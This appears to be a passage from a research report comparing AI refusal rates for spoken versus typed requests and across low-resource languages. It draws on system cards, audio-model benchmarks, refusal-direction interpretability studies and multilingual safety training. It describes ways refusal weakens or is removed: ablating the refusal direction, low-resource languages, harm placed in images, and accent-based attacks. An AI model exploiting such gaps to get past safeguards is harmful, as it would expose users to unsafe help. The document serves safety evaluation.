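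OpenAI deliberately made the voice product stricter about erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative than the same words in text. The product blocked answers when the transcript of a request contained such language. If a tester found more refusals in the finished voice product than in ChatGPT's text mode, the difference could therefore be intentional.

A separate classifier ended the conversation if GPT-4o drifted from its approved voices, regardless of what the user had requested. OpenAI warned that this could cut off more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. Testers who count every disconnection as a refusal would therefore overstate the model's caution in those languages.

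### What later voice cards report

Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reported on many more kinds of spoken request but did not compare them with text requests. It covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, which can listen and talk at the same time and pass harder tasks to other OpenAI models. The safety of the result then depends partly on the other model's training.

OpenAI ran one test on recordings from users who had agreed to share them and another on synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the earlier Advanced Voice Mode. A score of 1 is perfect.

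| Category | Real recordings, earlier model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, earlier model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

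These improvements are probably overstated, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the earlier models handled badly. If an old and a new model each failed on 10% of requests, but on unrelated ones, then on a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0 and the new one about 0.9, although neither is safer. OpenAI's selection was much less extreme, since the earlier model still scored 0.96 in two categories. The rise for illicit behaviour is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but readers can't tell from the table how large that improvement was.

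Results for emotional reliance rose on synthetic speech but fell on real recordings, though OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant. OpenAI attributes the difference to real conversations tending to be longer and more ambiguous. If that is right, the synthetic speech that most researchers use may make voice models look safer than they are in ordinary conversation.

The card gives no text scores for the same requests, so these figures can't be used to measure a gap between speech and text. GPT-Live-1's 0.97 for illicit behaviour could be better or worse than its score on typed versions of the requests. The card also doesn't break down the scores by language, although the outside testers worked in several.

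OpenAI also sells voice models to other companies. It says that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 15.2% higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions. A model with a higher score should misunderstand fewer requests, but the test doesn't directly measure refusal.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) gives no refusal scores for speech. It refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which these audio models are based, for its approach to safety testing. The missing scores matter less than they would for a chatbot, because a translator should often pass on a threat rather than refuse to translate it. Google DeepMind warns that Live Translate can struggle to detect the language when a speaker has a non-native accent. The Gemini 3.5 Audio card does not cover Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google's conversational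 voice model.

### Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4

In March 2026, Aloufi and colleagues tested two models that process audio directly and have downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. They chose 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, and gave each model every request both as text and as speech. A single synthetic voice with an American accent read them all, so differences between speakers could not affect the comparison.

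A judge model first decided whether the tested model had understood the request. If it had, the judge labelled the answer as a refusal, a harmless answer, a risky answer with warnings or a harmful answer. The last two count as unsafe here.

| Understood spoken requests | Phi-4 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless answer | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answer | 9.9% | 11.4% |

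The percentages for each category imply that Phi-4 understood about 1,340 of the 1,400 spoken requests and Qwen2-Audio about 1,270. If every misunderstood request got a harmless reply, the unsafe-response rate over all 1,400 would be 9.6% for Phi-4 and 10.4% for Qwen2-Audio. Excluding misunderstood requests roughly doubles the difference between the models, from 0.8 points to 1.5, but both differences are within the margin of error, which is at least 2.3 points if the samples are independent.

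Refusal rates were often a poor guide to safety. On controversial topics, Phi-4 refused 10% of the requests it understood but gave unsafe answers to only 1%, because it usually discussed the subject harmlessly. Its highest unsafe-response rate was 19%, for animal abuse, while Qwen2-Audio's was 21%, for drug abuse. Each of these categories had fewer than 100 understood requests, so the margins of error are about eight percentage points.

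The judge's labels are also not very reliable. A team member who labelled a sample of answers without seeing the judge's decisions agreed with its safety labels only 68% of the time. The paper's overall agreement figure of 85% is higher because it includes easier questions, such as whether the model had understood. Some disagreements may have been over whether an answer was a refusal or a harmless reply, which would not change the unsafe-response rate.

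### How much safety the two models lost in speech

Aloufi and colleagues compared speech with text using "cross-modal safety inconsistency", which they describe as the relative loss of safety when a request moves from text to audio. It was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. They don't give a formula or the rates for text, and the size of the gap between speech and text depends heavily on what the percentages refer to.

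| If the percentage is | Qwen2-Audio, text to speech | Phi-4, text to speech |
|---|---|---|
| The relative fall in refusals | 67% to 46% | 64% to 50% |
| The relative rise in unsafe answers | 8.7% to 11.4% | 8.1% to 9.9% |

On the first reading, the models' refusal rates were 21 and 14 points lower for spoken requests than for typed ones. On the second, speech raised the rate of unsafe answers by less than three points, about as much as in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o. The percentages can't be a relative fall in the share of safe answers, because both models would then have needed to answer more than 100% of the typed requests safely. They might instead be the share of requests that got a less safe answer in speech. In that case there might be no overall gap, since other requests could have got a safer answer in speech. The paper reports that the models were often more vulnerable to spoken requests,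 but not by how much.

Phi-4's answers tended to be more toxic (rude or hateful) when the request was spoken, while Qwen2-Audio's tended to be more toxic when it was typed. Aloufi and colleagues describe the differences as not very large. These differences are not a speech version of the English reversal, because toxicity is not the same as unsafe help.

The paper concludes that the way a model takes in sound causes these differences, but its experiment can't establish this. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4 belong to the same group in the paper's own classification, and the test included no cascaded assistant. The two models connect the sound encoder to the language model in different ways, but they also come from different companies and have different training data. A better test would give one text model the same requests, once as transcripts and once through a sound encoder.

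### Spoken requests to wearable assistants

Smart glasses with a built-in assistant combine speech with camera footage. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied this use in *Safety for Whom?* with 872 short first-person videos and 2,902 harmful questions about them, read aloud by a synthetic voice. The table gives the overall unsafe-response rate for each of the ten models.

| Model | Reply | Unsafe-response rate |
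|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | Text | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Google) | Speech | 46.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (Google) | Text | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Text | 57.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Text | 66.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Text | 67.4% |
| VITA-1.5 | Text | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (Alibaba) | Text | 76.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Text | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (Alibaba) | Text | 86.6% |

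The rates are high partly because an answer counted as unsafe if it did not point out the risk, even if it gave no real help. Failures to answer for an unrelated reason, such as not seeing an object in the video, also counted as unsafe, although they made up under 2% of answers in a smaller test of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Some of the requests are also mild, such as asking whether it is fine, just this once, not to fill in the log for a company car.

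Six of the models could reply in speech or in writing. For five of them, the unsafe-response rate differed by less than one point between the two, while Baichuan's was 6.7 points higher in speech.

Han and colleagues mostly report the unsafe-response rate for each type of harm as a difference from the model's overall rate. Adding these differences to Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate of 58% gives about 30% for physical harm and 75% for psychological harm. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the rates were 68% for physical harm, 75% for financial harm, 84% for privacy and 86% for psychological harm. The gap between physical harm and other harms was therefore much larger for Gemini 3 Flash, and its overall rate is a poor guide to its rate for any one of these harms.

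The team published full rates for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a sample of 290 requests. They gave the model each request in five synthetic voices, two of children and three of adults.

| Type of harm | Requests | Unsafe-response rate, standard voice | Range over five voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 63 | 69.8% | 65.1–73.0% |
| Psychological | 53 | 75.5% | 69.8–75.5% |
| Financial | 48 | 66.7% | 60.4–66.7% |
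| Privacy | 34 | 76.5% | 70.6–79.4% |
| Sexual | 44 | 65.9% | 61.4–65.9% |
| Societal | 48 | 79.2% | 75.0–81.2% |

The order of the types is uncertain because each had so few requests that the margins of error are 11 to 14 points. The comparison between voices is more precise because every voice used the same requests. Over all 290 requests, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 68.3% to 72.1% across voices, and no two voices differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. When users asked about harming themselves or putting themselves at risk, the model gave unsafe answers to 80.6% of requests in both child voices and about the same share in adult voices.

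Consistency between voices is usually desirable, but here it means that the model was no more careful when the speaker sounded like a child. It is harder to say whether it should be, because a voice is an unreliable guide to age, and a model that relied on it would sometimes refuse adults with high voices.

Han and colleagues did not measure refusal of the same requests in text, so these results don't show whether speech made the models less safe. They did compare speech with text on whether a model could identify what the user wanted to do and the harm it might cause, and eight of nine models did worse with speech. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash (72.1% to 70.7%) and Muse Spark (84.4% to 82.8%) than for VITA-1.5 (26.0% to 13.7%).

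Failing to understand spoken requests seems to have had little effect on refusal. VITA refused 31% of the spoken requests it understood and 25% of those it didn't. If those shares also hold for text, a 12-point fall in understanding lowered its refusal rate by less than one point. The same calculation for Gemini gives about a third of a point. Gemini's larger problem was that it answered half of the requests it had correctly identified as harmful.

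### Separating speech from language and accent

To separate the effect of speech from the effect of language, a tester needs four versions of each request: text and speech in English, and text and speech in another language. Suppose a model has these unsafe-response rates.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 4% |
| Swahili | 10% | 18% |

Switching from text to speech adds 2 points in English, and switching from English to Swahili adds 8 points in text. If the two effects just added up, the rate for spoken Swahili would be 2 + 2 + 8 = 12%. The combination adds another 6 points, for a rate of 18%, perhaps because the model had few spoken Swahili examples in its safety training. A tester with only the speech results would report a language gap of 14 points and could not tell that 8 of them already existed in text.

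Mishearing could also hide part of the gap, as failure to understand does with typed requests. With a cascaded assistant, the tester can check this by typing the recogniser's transcript into the text model. If the model responds differently to the transcript and the original text, the difference must come from mishearing or chance.

The effect of accent has to be tested separately, by having several people say the same English sentence. Aloufi and colleagues did this with American, English, Irish, Australian, Indian and African accents. For Phi-4, the severity of unsafe answers differed most between the African accent and the English and American ones. For Qwen2-Audio, it differed most between the Indian accent and the American and Australian ones. The metric measures only the size of the difference between two groups, so it can't show whether Indian or African speakers got more harmful answers.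 A single "African" accent is also a very coarse category.

OpenAI found no such differences for GPT-4o, but it used different voices and requests. Neither test changed the language. According to Han and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr on multilingual and multi-accent jailbreaks found that accents and acoustic distortions made attacks on audio models more successful. This evidence is about deliberate attacks, so it does not measure the speech gap for plain requests in Swahili, or in English with a Swahili accent.

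### Matched tests of commercial voice products

None of the independent tests above compared refusal of the same requests in text and speech on a deployed voice product. Aloufi and colleagues made this comparison, but on two downloadable models. Han and colleagues tested commercial models from Google and Meta, but compared text and speech only on understanding. The only such refusal comparison for a commercial voice model is OpenAI's own 2024 result for GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o's voice mode.

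This evidence is too limited to rank developers by how much their models' refusals differ between speech and text. Muse Spark's low unsafe-response rate is a good reason to prefer it to Gemini 3 Flash for spoken questions about a video, but its refusals could be either more or less reliable in text than in speech. The GPT-4o result suggests that a model that processes audio directly can refuse almost as reliably in speech as in text, at least when the recording is clear and in English, but other developers' models may not.

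An independent test would not be difficult to run, but it would need to be fairly large to be useful. If the samples were independent, a tester would need about 2,200 requests in each medium to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-4o's (5% versus 7%). MultiJail's 315 requests would be enough to detect only a much larger gap.

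## Why refusal does not carry over to other languages and inputs

In many cases, models fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages because they do not understand them. This does not explain coherent harmful answers, such as those Gemma gave in Somali. Other possible causes are a weak internal signal that a request is dangerous, safety training mostly in English, and filters that work less well in some languages. Researchers need a model's weights to look for the internal signal, so the evidence about it comes from small open models and not from GPT, Claude or Gemini.

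### How researchers find a refusal direction

When a language model processes a request, each layer represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction in that space that is associated with refusal.

The usual method compares averages. Researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer when the model reaches the end of each request. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

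difference = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

Dividing this difference by its own length gives the direction. A request's score measures how far along the direction its activations lie.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (5, 7) for harmful requests and (2, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. This is closer to the average score for harmful requests, 8.6, than to the average for harmless ones, 3.6.

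Such a difference could reflect topic or writing style rather than refusal, so researchers also change the activations while the model is running. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, credit this test to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. Removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

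### A direction that many languages share

In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang and colleagues applied the method to other languages using PolyRefuse, a set of English requests machine-translated into 13 other languages. According to Aziz and colleagues, the result was that refusal directions transfer between languages in which a model's safety training works. Wang and colleagues suggested that refusal weakens in lower-resource languages because models are less proficient in them, so the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap.

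Aziz and colleagues challenged that explanation in June 2026. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. The low-resource group was Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives average refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful, 10 high-resource languages | Harmful, 7 medium-resource | Harmful, 6 low-resource | Harmless, 6 low-resource |
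|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

The team computed a single direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it almost ended Qwen's refusals of harmful requests in those languages and cut the other two models' refusal rates below 15%. Scores along the same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests tended to score lower in low-resource languages than the same requests did in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often detect the harm but fail to refuse.

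The study's best evidence that the models already had usable information about harm in low-resource languages is a partial fix. The researchers built a small classifier that reads the activations and labels each request as harmful or harmless. The system then adds the refusal direction if the label is "harmful" and removes it otherwise. The researchers calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Refusal of harmful requests in those languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. So few examples could hardly have taught a model what harm looks like in a language such as Khmer.

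However, a weak signal doesn't explain every failure. In 68% of the cases where Qwen still failed to refuse, the classifier had correctly labelled the request as harmful and the system had added the direction. The same was true of only 6% of Gemma's remaining failures. In the rest, the classifier had mislabelled the request.

Qwen's poor command of these languages may be part of the reason. The judge counted garbled and irrelevant answers as failures to refuse. Counting answers this way also made refusal gaps look worse in Dahir's Somali test. On four-option exam questions in four of the six languages, the three models scored 23% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could react to a few alarming words in Amharic without understanding the sentence or being able to write a refusal.

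The harmful requests also came from sets such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so some of the separation may reflect topic or style instead of harm. The paper's title is therefore too strong, at least for Qwen, but its evidence does rule out a complete lack of information about harm as the general explanation for inconsistent refusal.

### The English signal in four African languages

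In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, a mostly African team, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and also rewrote them to fit local culture.

The team calculated the difference between harmful and harmless activations separately in English and in each African language. It then measured how much of the English difference the other language reproduced:

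retained share = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference).

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. A share of 100% means the whole English signal appears in the other language. A negative share means harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average. The table gives the shares for the literal translations at layer 16.

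| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

The share is below 10% in 11 of the 12 cases and negative in six. The exception is Llama in Swahili. Native speakers who read the answers also found that Llama refused comparatively better in Swahili. The culturally adapted requests gave similar shares, so unfamiliar local references are not the main cause of the weak signal.

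Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, because they did not add or remove the direction. They also warn that models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which may distort the activations before any safety signal forms. But in one case they document, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so failure to understand the language can't be the whole explanation.

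### Which of these findings can hold together

The 2025 and August 2026 findings conflict only if "universal" means every language. Wang and colleagues limited their claim to languages in which safety training works, and small open models have had little or no safety training in Twi or Hausa.

The June and August results are mostly compatible, because a weak signal can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that the two kinds of request score 10 points apart on average in English and 0.8 points apart in Twi, so that Twi retains 8% of the English signal. If scores within each group of Twi requests have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, a random harmful request still outscores a random harmless one about 92% of the time. The model could tell the two kinds apart, but it would refuse almost no Twi requests if it refused only those that score several points above a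 typical harmless one.

The negative shares in the August study are harder to reconcile with the June study. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili in Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and three of those four combinations have negative shares. In those three, harmful requests should score no higher than harmless ones, yet the June study found the two well separated in every low-resource language. The studies used different requests, and the June direction came from ten languages while the August one came from English alone. For Llama, they also measured different layers, 10 and 16. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and a test that added the direction to the August requests would help settle it.

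All three findings can therefore be true in a limited form. Languages in which safety training works share a refusal direction, and some low-resource languages produce a weaker version of the same signal. Whether researchers find any of this signal in Amharic depends on how they measure it.

*Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, found that harmful requests in low-resource languages register too weakly along the refusal directions, leaving the refusal mechanism "intact but untriggered". The benchmark sorts languages into four tiers by resources, and in every model tested, safety changed sharply between the second and third tiers. This suggests that the loss of refusal may be abrupt, so a developer that tests only well-resourced languages could miss it.

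### The same signal in requests with images

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the same method to study why Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B refuse less often when the harm is in a picture. Their paper, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reports a pilot in which answers were safe 98.3% of the time when the text was explicitly harmful, but only 53.3% when the harm was in the picture.

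The team read 200 of Qwen's unsafe answers to requests with innocent text. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without recognising the risk. For example, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave general advice on changing its parts. Most of these failures therefore resemble those in the June account of low-resource languages, in which a model registers the content but doesn't refuse.

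To examine the models' activations, Xiao and colleagues paired each harmful picture with two texts that had the same underlying intent, one explicitly harmful and one innocently worded. The two versions produced similar activations along an axis for general meaning but very different ones along the refusal axis. With the same picture, the explicit wording shifted the model towards refusal.

They also computed the average difference between harmful text requests the models refused and harmful picture requests the models answered. Adding this difference to the picture requests raised a score for how likely the model was to begin a refusal. It generally raised the score for harmless picture questions too, but at some layers the effect on harmful ones was much larger. This suggests that the models can refuse harmful picture requests if the signal from text reaches the right layers.

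The paper's evidence on attention is weaker. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Harmful words got 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while harmful parts of pictures got 3.0% of the attention paid to images. These shares are hard to interpret unless we know how much of each input was harmful. If the model spread its attention evenly, one harmful word in a six-word request would get about 17%, and a small object in a large photograph might get 3%.

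These experiments covered images but not speech. A model that processes sound directly could have the same problem, because its sound encoder might produce a weaker danger signal than typed words do. A cascaded voice assistant could not have the problem in this form, because its text model reads an ordinary transcript.

### How safety training opens a gap

A language gap can emerge during safety training even if the model barely had one before. Shen and colleagues measured the gap in Llama-2-7B before and after several kinds of training. Two of their experiments used the same safety data in English and in machine translations into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

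| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Trained on translated example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Then trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Meta's training made the model safer in both high-resource and low-resource languages. It helped much more in high-resource languages, so the safety gap between the two groups grew to seven times its original size.

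The gap also appeared when every language had the same amount of safety data, so a shortage of safety data in low-resource languages can't be the only cause. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of general text, little of it in Hausa or Igbo. Their direct test only weakly supports this explanation. They applied the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama-2 that had learned from additional multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both high- and low-resource languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Poor translations could also have made the safety data less useful in the low-resource languages.

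### English-only training in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested more directly whether safety training in English is enough. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then trained models by direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the other.

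The starting models were 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The table shows unsafe-response rates on 1,400 test requests per language. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
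|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusal removed | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages, no English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original chat model | | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

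Most of the benefit of English training carried over to other languages. For the 70B model, fewer than 3,000 English examples cut the unsafe-response rate in the lower-resource group from 69% to 9%, though the rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all twelve languages cut the group's rate to under 1%.

The 8B results don't support the paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient. English-only training worked better than training in all twelve languages, both in the lower-resource group (3.3% against 6.0%) and on average over all twelve languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the twelve-language set gave the lowest overall rates for both models, but their table shows that for the 8B model it gave the highest overall rate of the four sets.

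The twelve-language set is also twelve times as large as the English one. In separate runs, the team trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training in English left 6.2% of responses in Latvian unsafe, compared with 8.1% after training in Latvian. Training in Latvian left 35.0% of responses in English unsafe, so training transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. The team did not repeat these single-language runs with the 70B model, so that model's better results from multilingual training may come partly from having more examples.

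Some of the 8B model's safety may have come from switching to English. After English-only training, its share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal counts as safe, but a Slovak speaker may not understand it. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

These results come from a favourable case. Meta had safety-trained the starting models before other developers removed their refusals, so the new training may have revived old behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch. Even the languages in the lower-resource group have far more digital text than Hausa or Twi, and the June study classed Polish as high-resource.

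Meta's original 8B model had the largest gap in the table. Meta lists all six higher-resource languages as supported for Llama 3.1, but none of the lower-resource ones. The original model's rate was 2.0% in the supported languages and 18.5% in the others, with the worst results in Latvian (34.6%) and Slovenian (33.7%).

### Whether reward models work in low-resource languages

Many developers also train with a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that further training can push the chatbot towards high-scoring ones. Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it scores the better of two answers higher, so random scoring gives an accuracy of 50%. If a reward model is no more accurate than that in Igbo, the chatbot can't learn anything useful from its scores in that language.

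*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 207 studies, of which only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. It reports that reward models are 63–66% accurate in high-resource languages and 49–50% accurate in low-resource ones, and concludes that safety training after pretraining can't fix the gap.

The review covers 207 studies, but this figure comes from a single reward model trained by Shen and colleagues. They tested two versions, one with an extra training technique, and each range runs from one version's result to the other's. They trained the model on machine-translated data, and it was mediocre even in high-resource languages. Training with it made the chatbot more harmful in both groups than training on example answers alone. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes primarily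 from one source and needs replication, yet elsewhere in the paper they write that it holds "regardless of model scale", which one small reward model can't show.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages. The ten best had average accuracies between 68% and 84%, well above chance. On safety questions, nine of those ten scored 3 to 12 points lower in other languages than in English. The test included none of the five low-resource languages from the earlier study, so these results don't refute the near-chance figure. They show that good reward models lose some accuracy in languages such as Hebrew and Persian but still work.

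Reward models may therefore be a serious weakness in languages like Igbo, but the evidence is limited. Developers can also avoid the problem by using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model and worked well in Latvian in the RefusEU experiments. Training on translated example answers also reduced harmful answers in Hausa, Igbo and the other low-resource languages by about 10 points on average.

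### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Commercial chatbots often have separate classifiers around the model. An input classifier labels a request before the model answers it, and an output classifier labels the answer before the user sees it. If a label is "unsafe", the product can block the exchange. With an output classifier, the rate that users experience is

unsafe-response rate of the product = unsafe-response rate of the model × (1 − share of unsafe answers caught).

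Suppose that a model answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely in English and 10% in Swahili, and that a classifier screening its answers catches 90% of the unsafe ones in English but only 50% in Swahili. Users then get unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful requests in English and 5% in Swahili. The classifier lowers both rates, but it also widens the ratio between them, so a harmful request in Swahili is 25 times as likely as one in English to get an unsafe answer, up from five times.

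Classifiers differ in the languages they officially cover. PolyGuard's makers describe it as a moderation tool for 17 languages, which include none of the six low-resource languages in the June study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers four of the six, but not Amharic or Yoruba.

Classifiers may disagree even when a language is officially covered. Aziz and colleagues used PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard to relabel the answers that GPT-4o-mini had judged. The table shows the resulting refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests.

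| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Thai | 71.3% | 76.2% | 88.4% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 95.6% |
| Swahili | 38.6% | 40.3% | Not supported |

Llama's refusal rate is 42 points lower in Korean than in English when GPT-4o-mini labels the answers, but the difference is less than 2 points when PolyGuard labels them. The human check covered only the six low-resource languages, so it can't show which labels are right for Korean. Part of the 42-point difference may come from GPT-4o-mini's instructions, which were to count an answer as a non-refusal if any part was useful or if the answer was garbled.

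Qwen3Guard's labels differed most from GPT-4o-mini's on answers to harmless requests in low-resource languages. Qwen3Guard labelled about 27% of Qwen's answers to harmless Burmese requests as refusals, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 8% as refusals. In English, both figures were close to 1% or below. A deployed filter checks for harm rather than refusal, but a classifier that misjudges refusal in Burmese may well misjudge harm there too.

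Safety classifiers are less accurate even on other dialects of English. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 classifiers on harmful content in 50 English dialects. Without extra training, accuracy averaged 82.8% on standard American English and 67.1% on the dialects. Training on dialect examples raised overall accuracy to 97.4% and removed nearly all of that gap, which suggests that classifiers can improve when their makers collect the right examples. The classifiers still missed about 6 percentage points more harmful content in six dialects. Lucas and colleagues take this remaining difference as evidence that later training can't make up for missing general text, but it is weaker evidence than the overall improvement.

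### What the causes imply for developers

Applying these findings to specific developers requires inference, because the large companies publish too little about their safety data or filters. Shen and colleagues note that Meta didn't reveal which languages were in Llama 2's safety training, even though anyone can download the model.

Differences in training are the most likely reason that models of similar size have such different gaps. In the June study, Gemma-2-9B refused 70% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. Google may have used more multilingual safety data than Meta or Alibaba. Gemma may also know these languages better, as it did in the Somali test.

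A model with weak safety training can also have a small gap between languages, as Llama-2 did before its safety training. This may explain why the models with the smallest gaps in Welo Data's study were among the least safe in English.

Grok and DeepSeek models were least safe in English. A weak refusal signal outside English cannot explain this, because it should make a model less safe in the other languages. The cause could be a filter that overreacts to other languages, as the Stanford team suggested, or training that made the models more willing to help mainly in English. Neither company has published enough information to determine the cause.

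Outsiders usually can't separate the effects of a commercial model's training from those of its filters. Two chatbots could have the same unsafe-response rate in Swahili even though one developer trained its model to refuse in Swahili and the other relied on a classifier. The difference would matter to a business that uses the model without the classifier, and only the developers can currently measure it.
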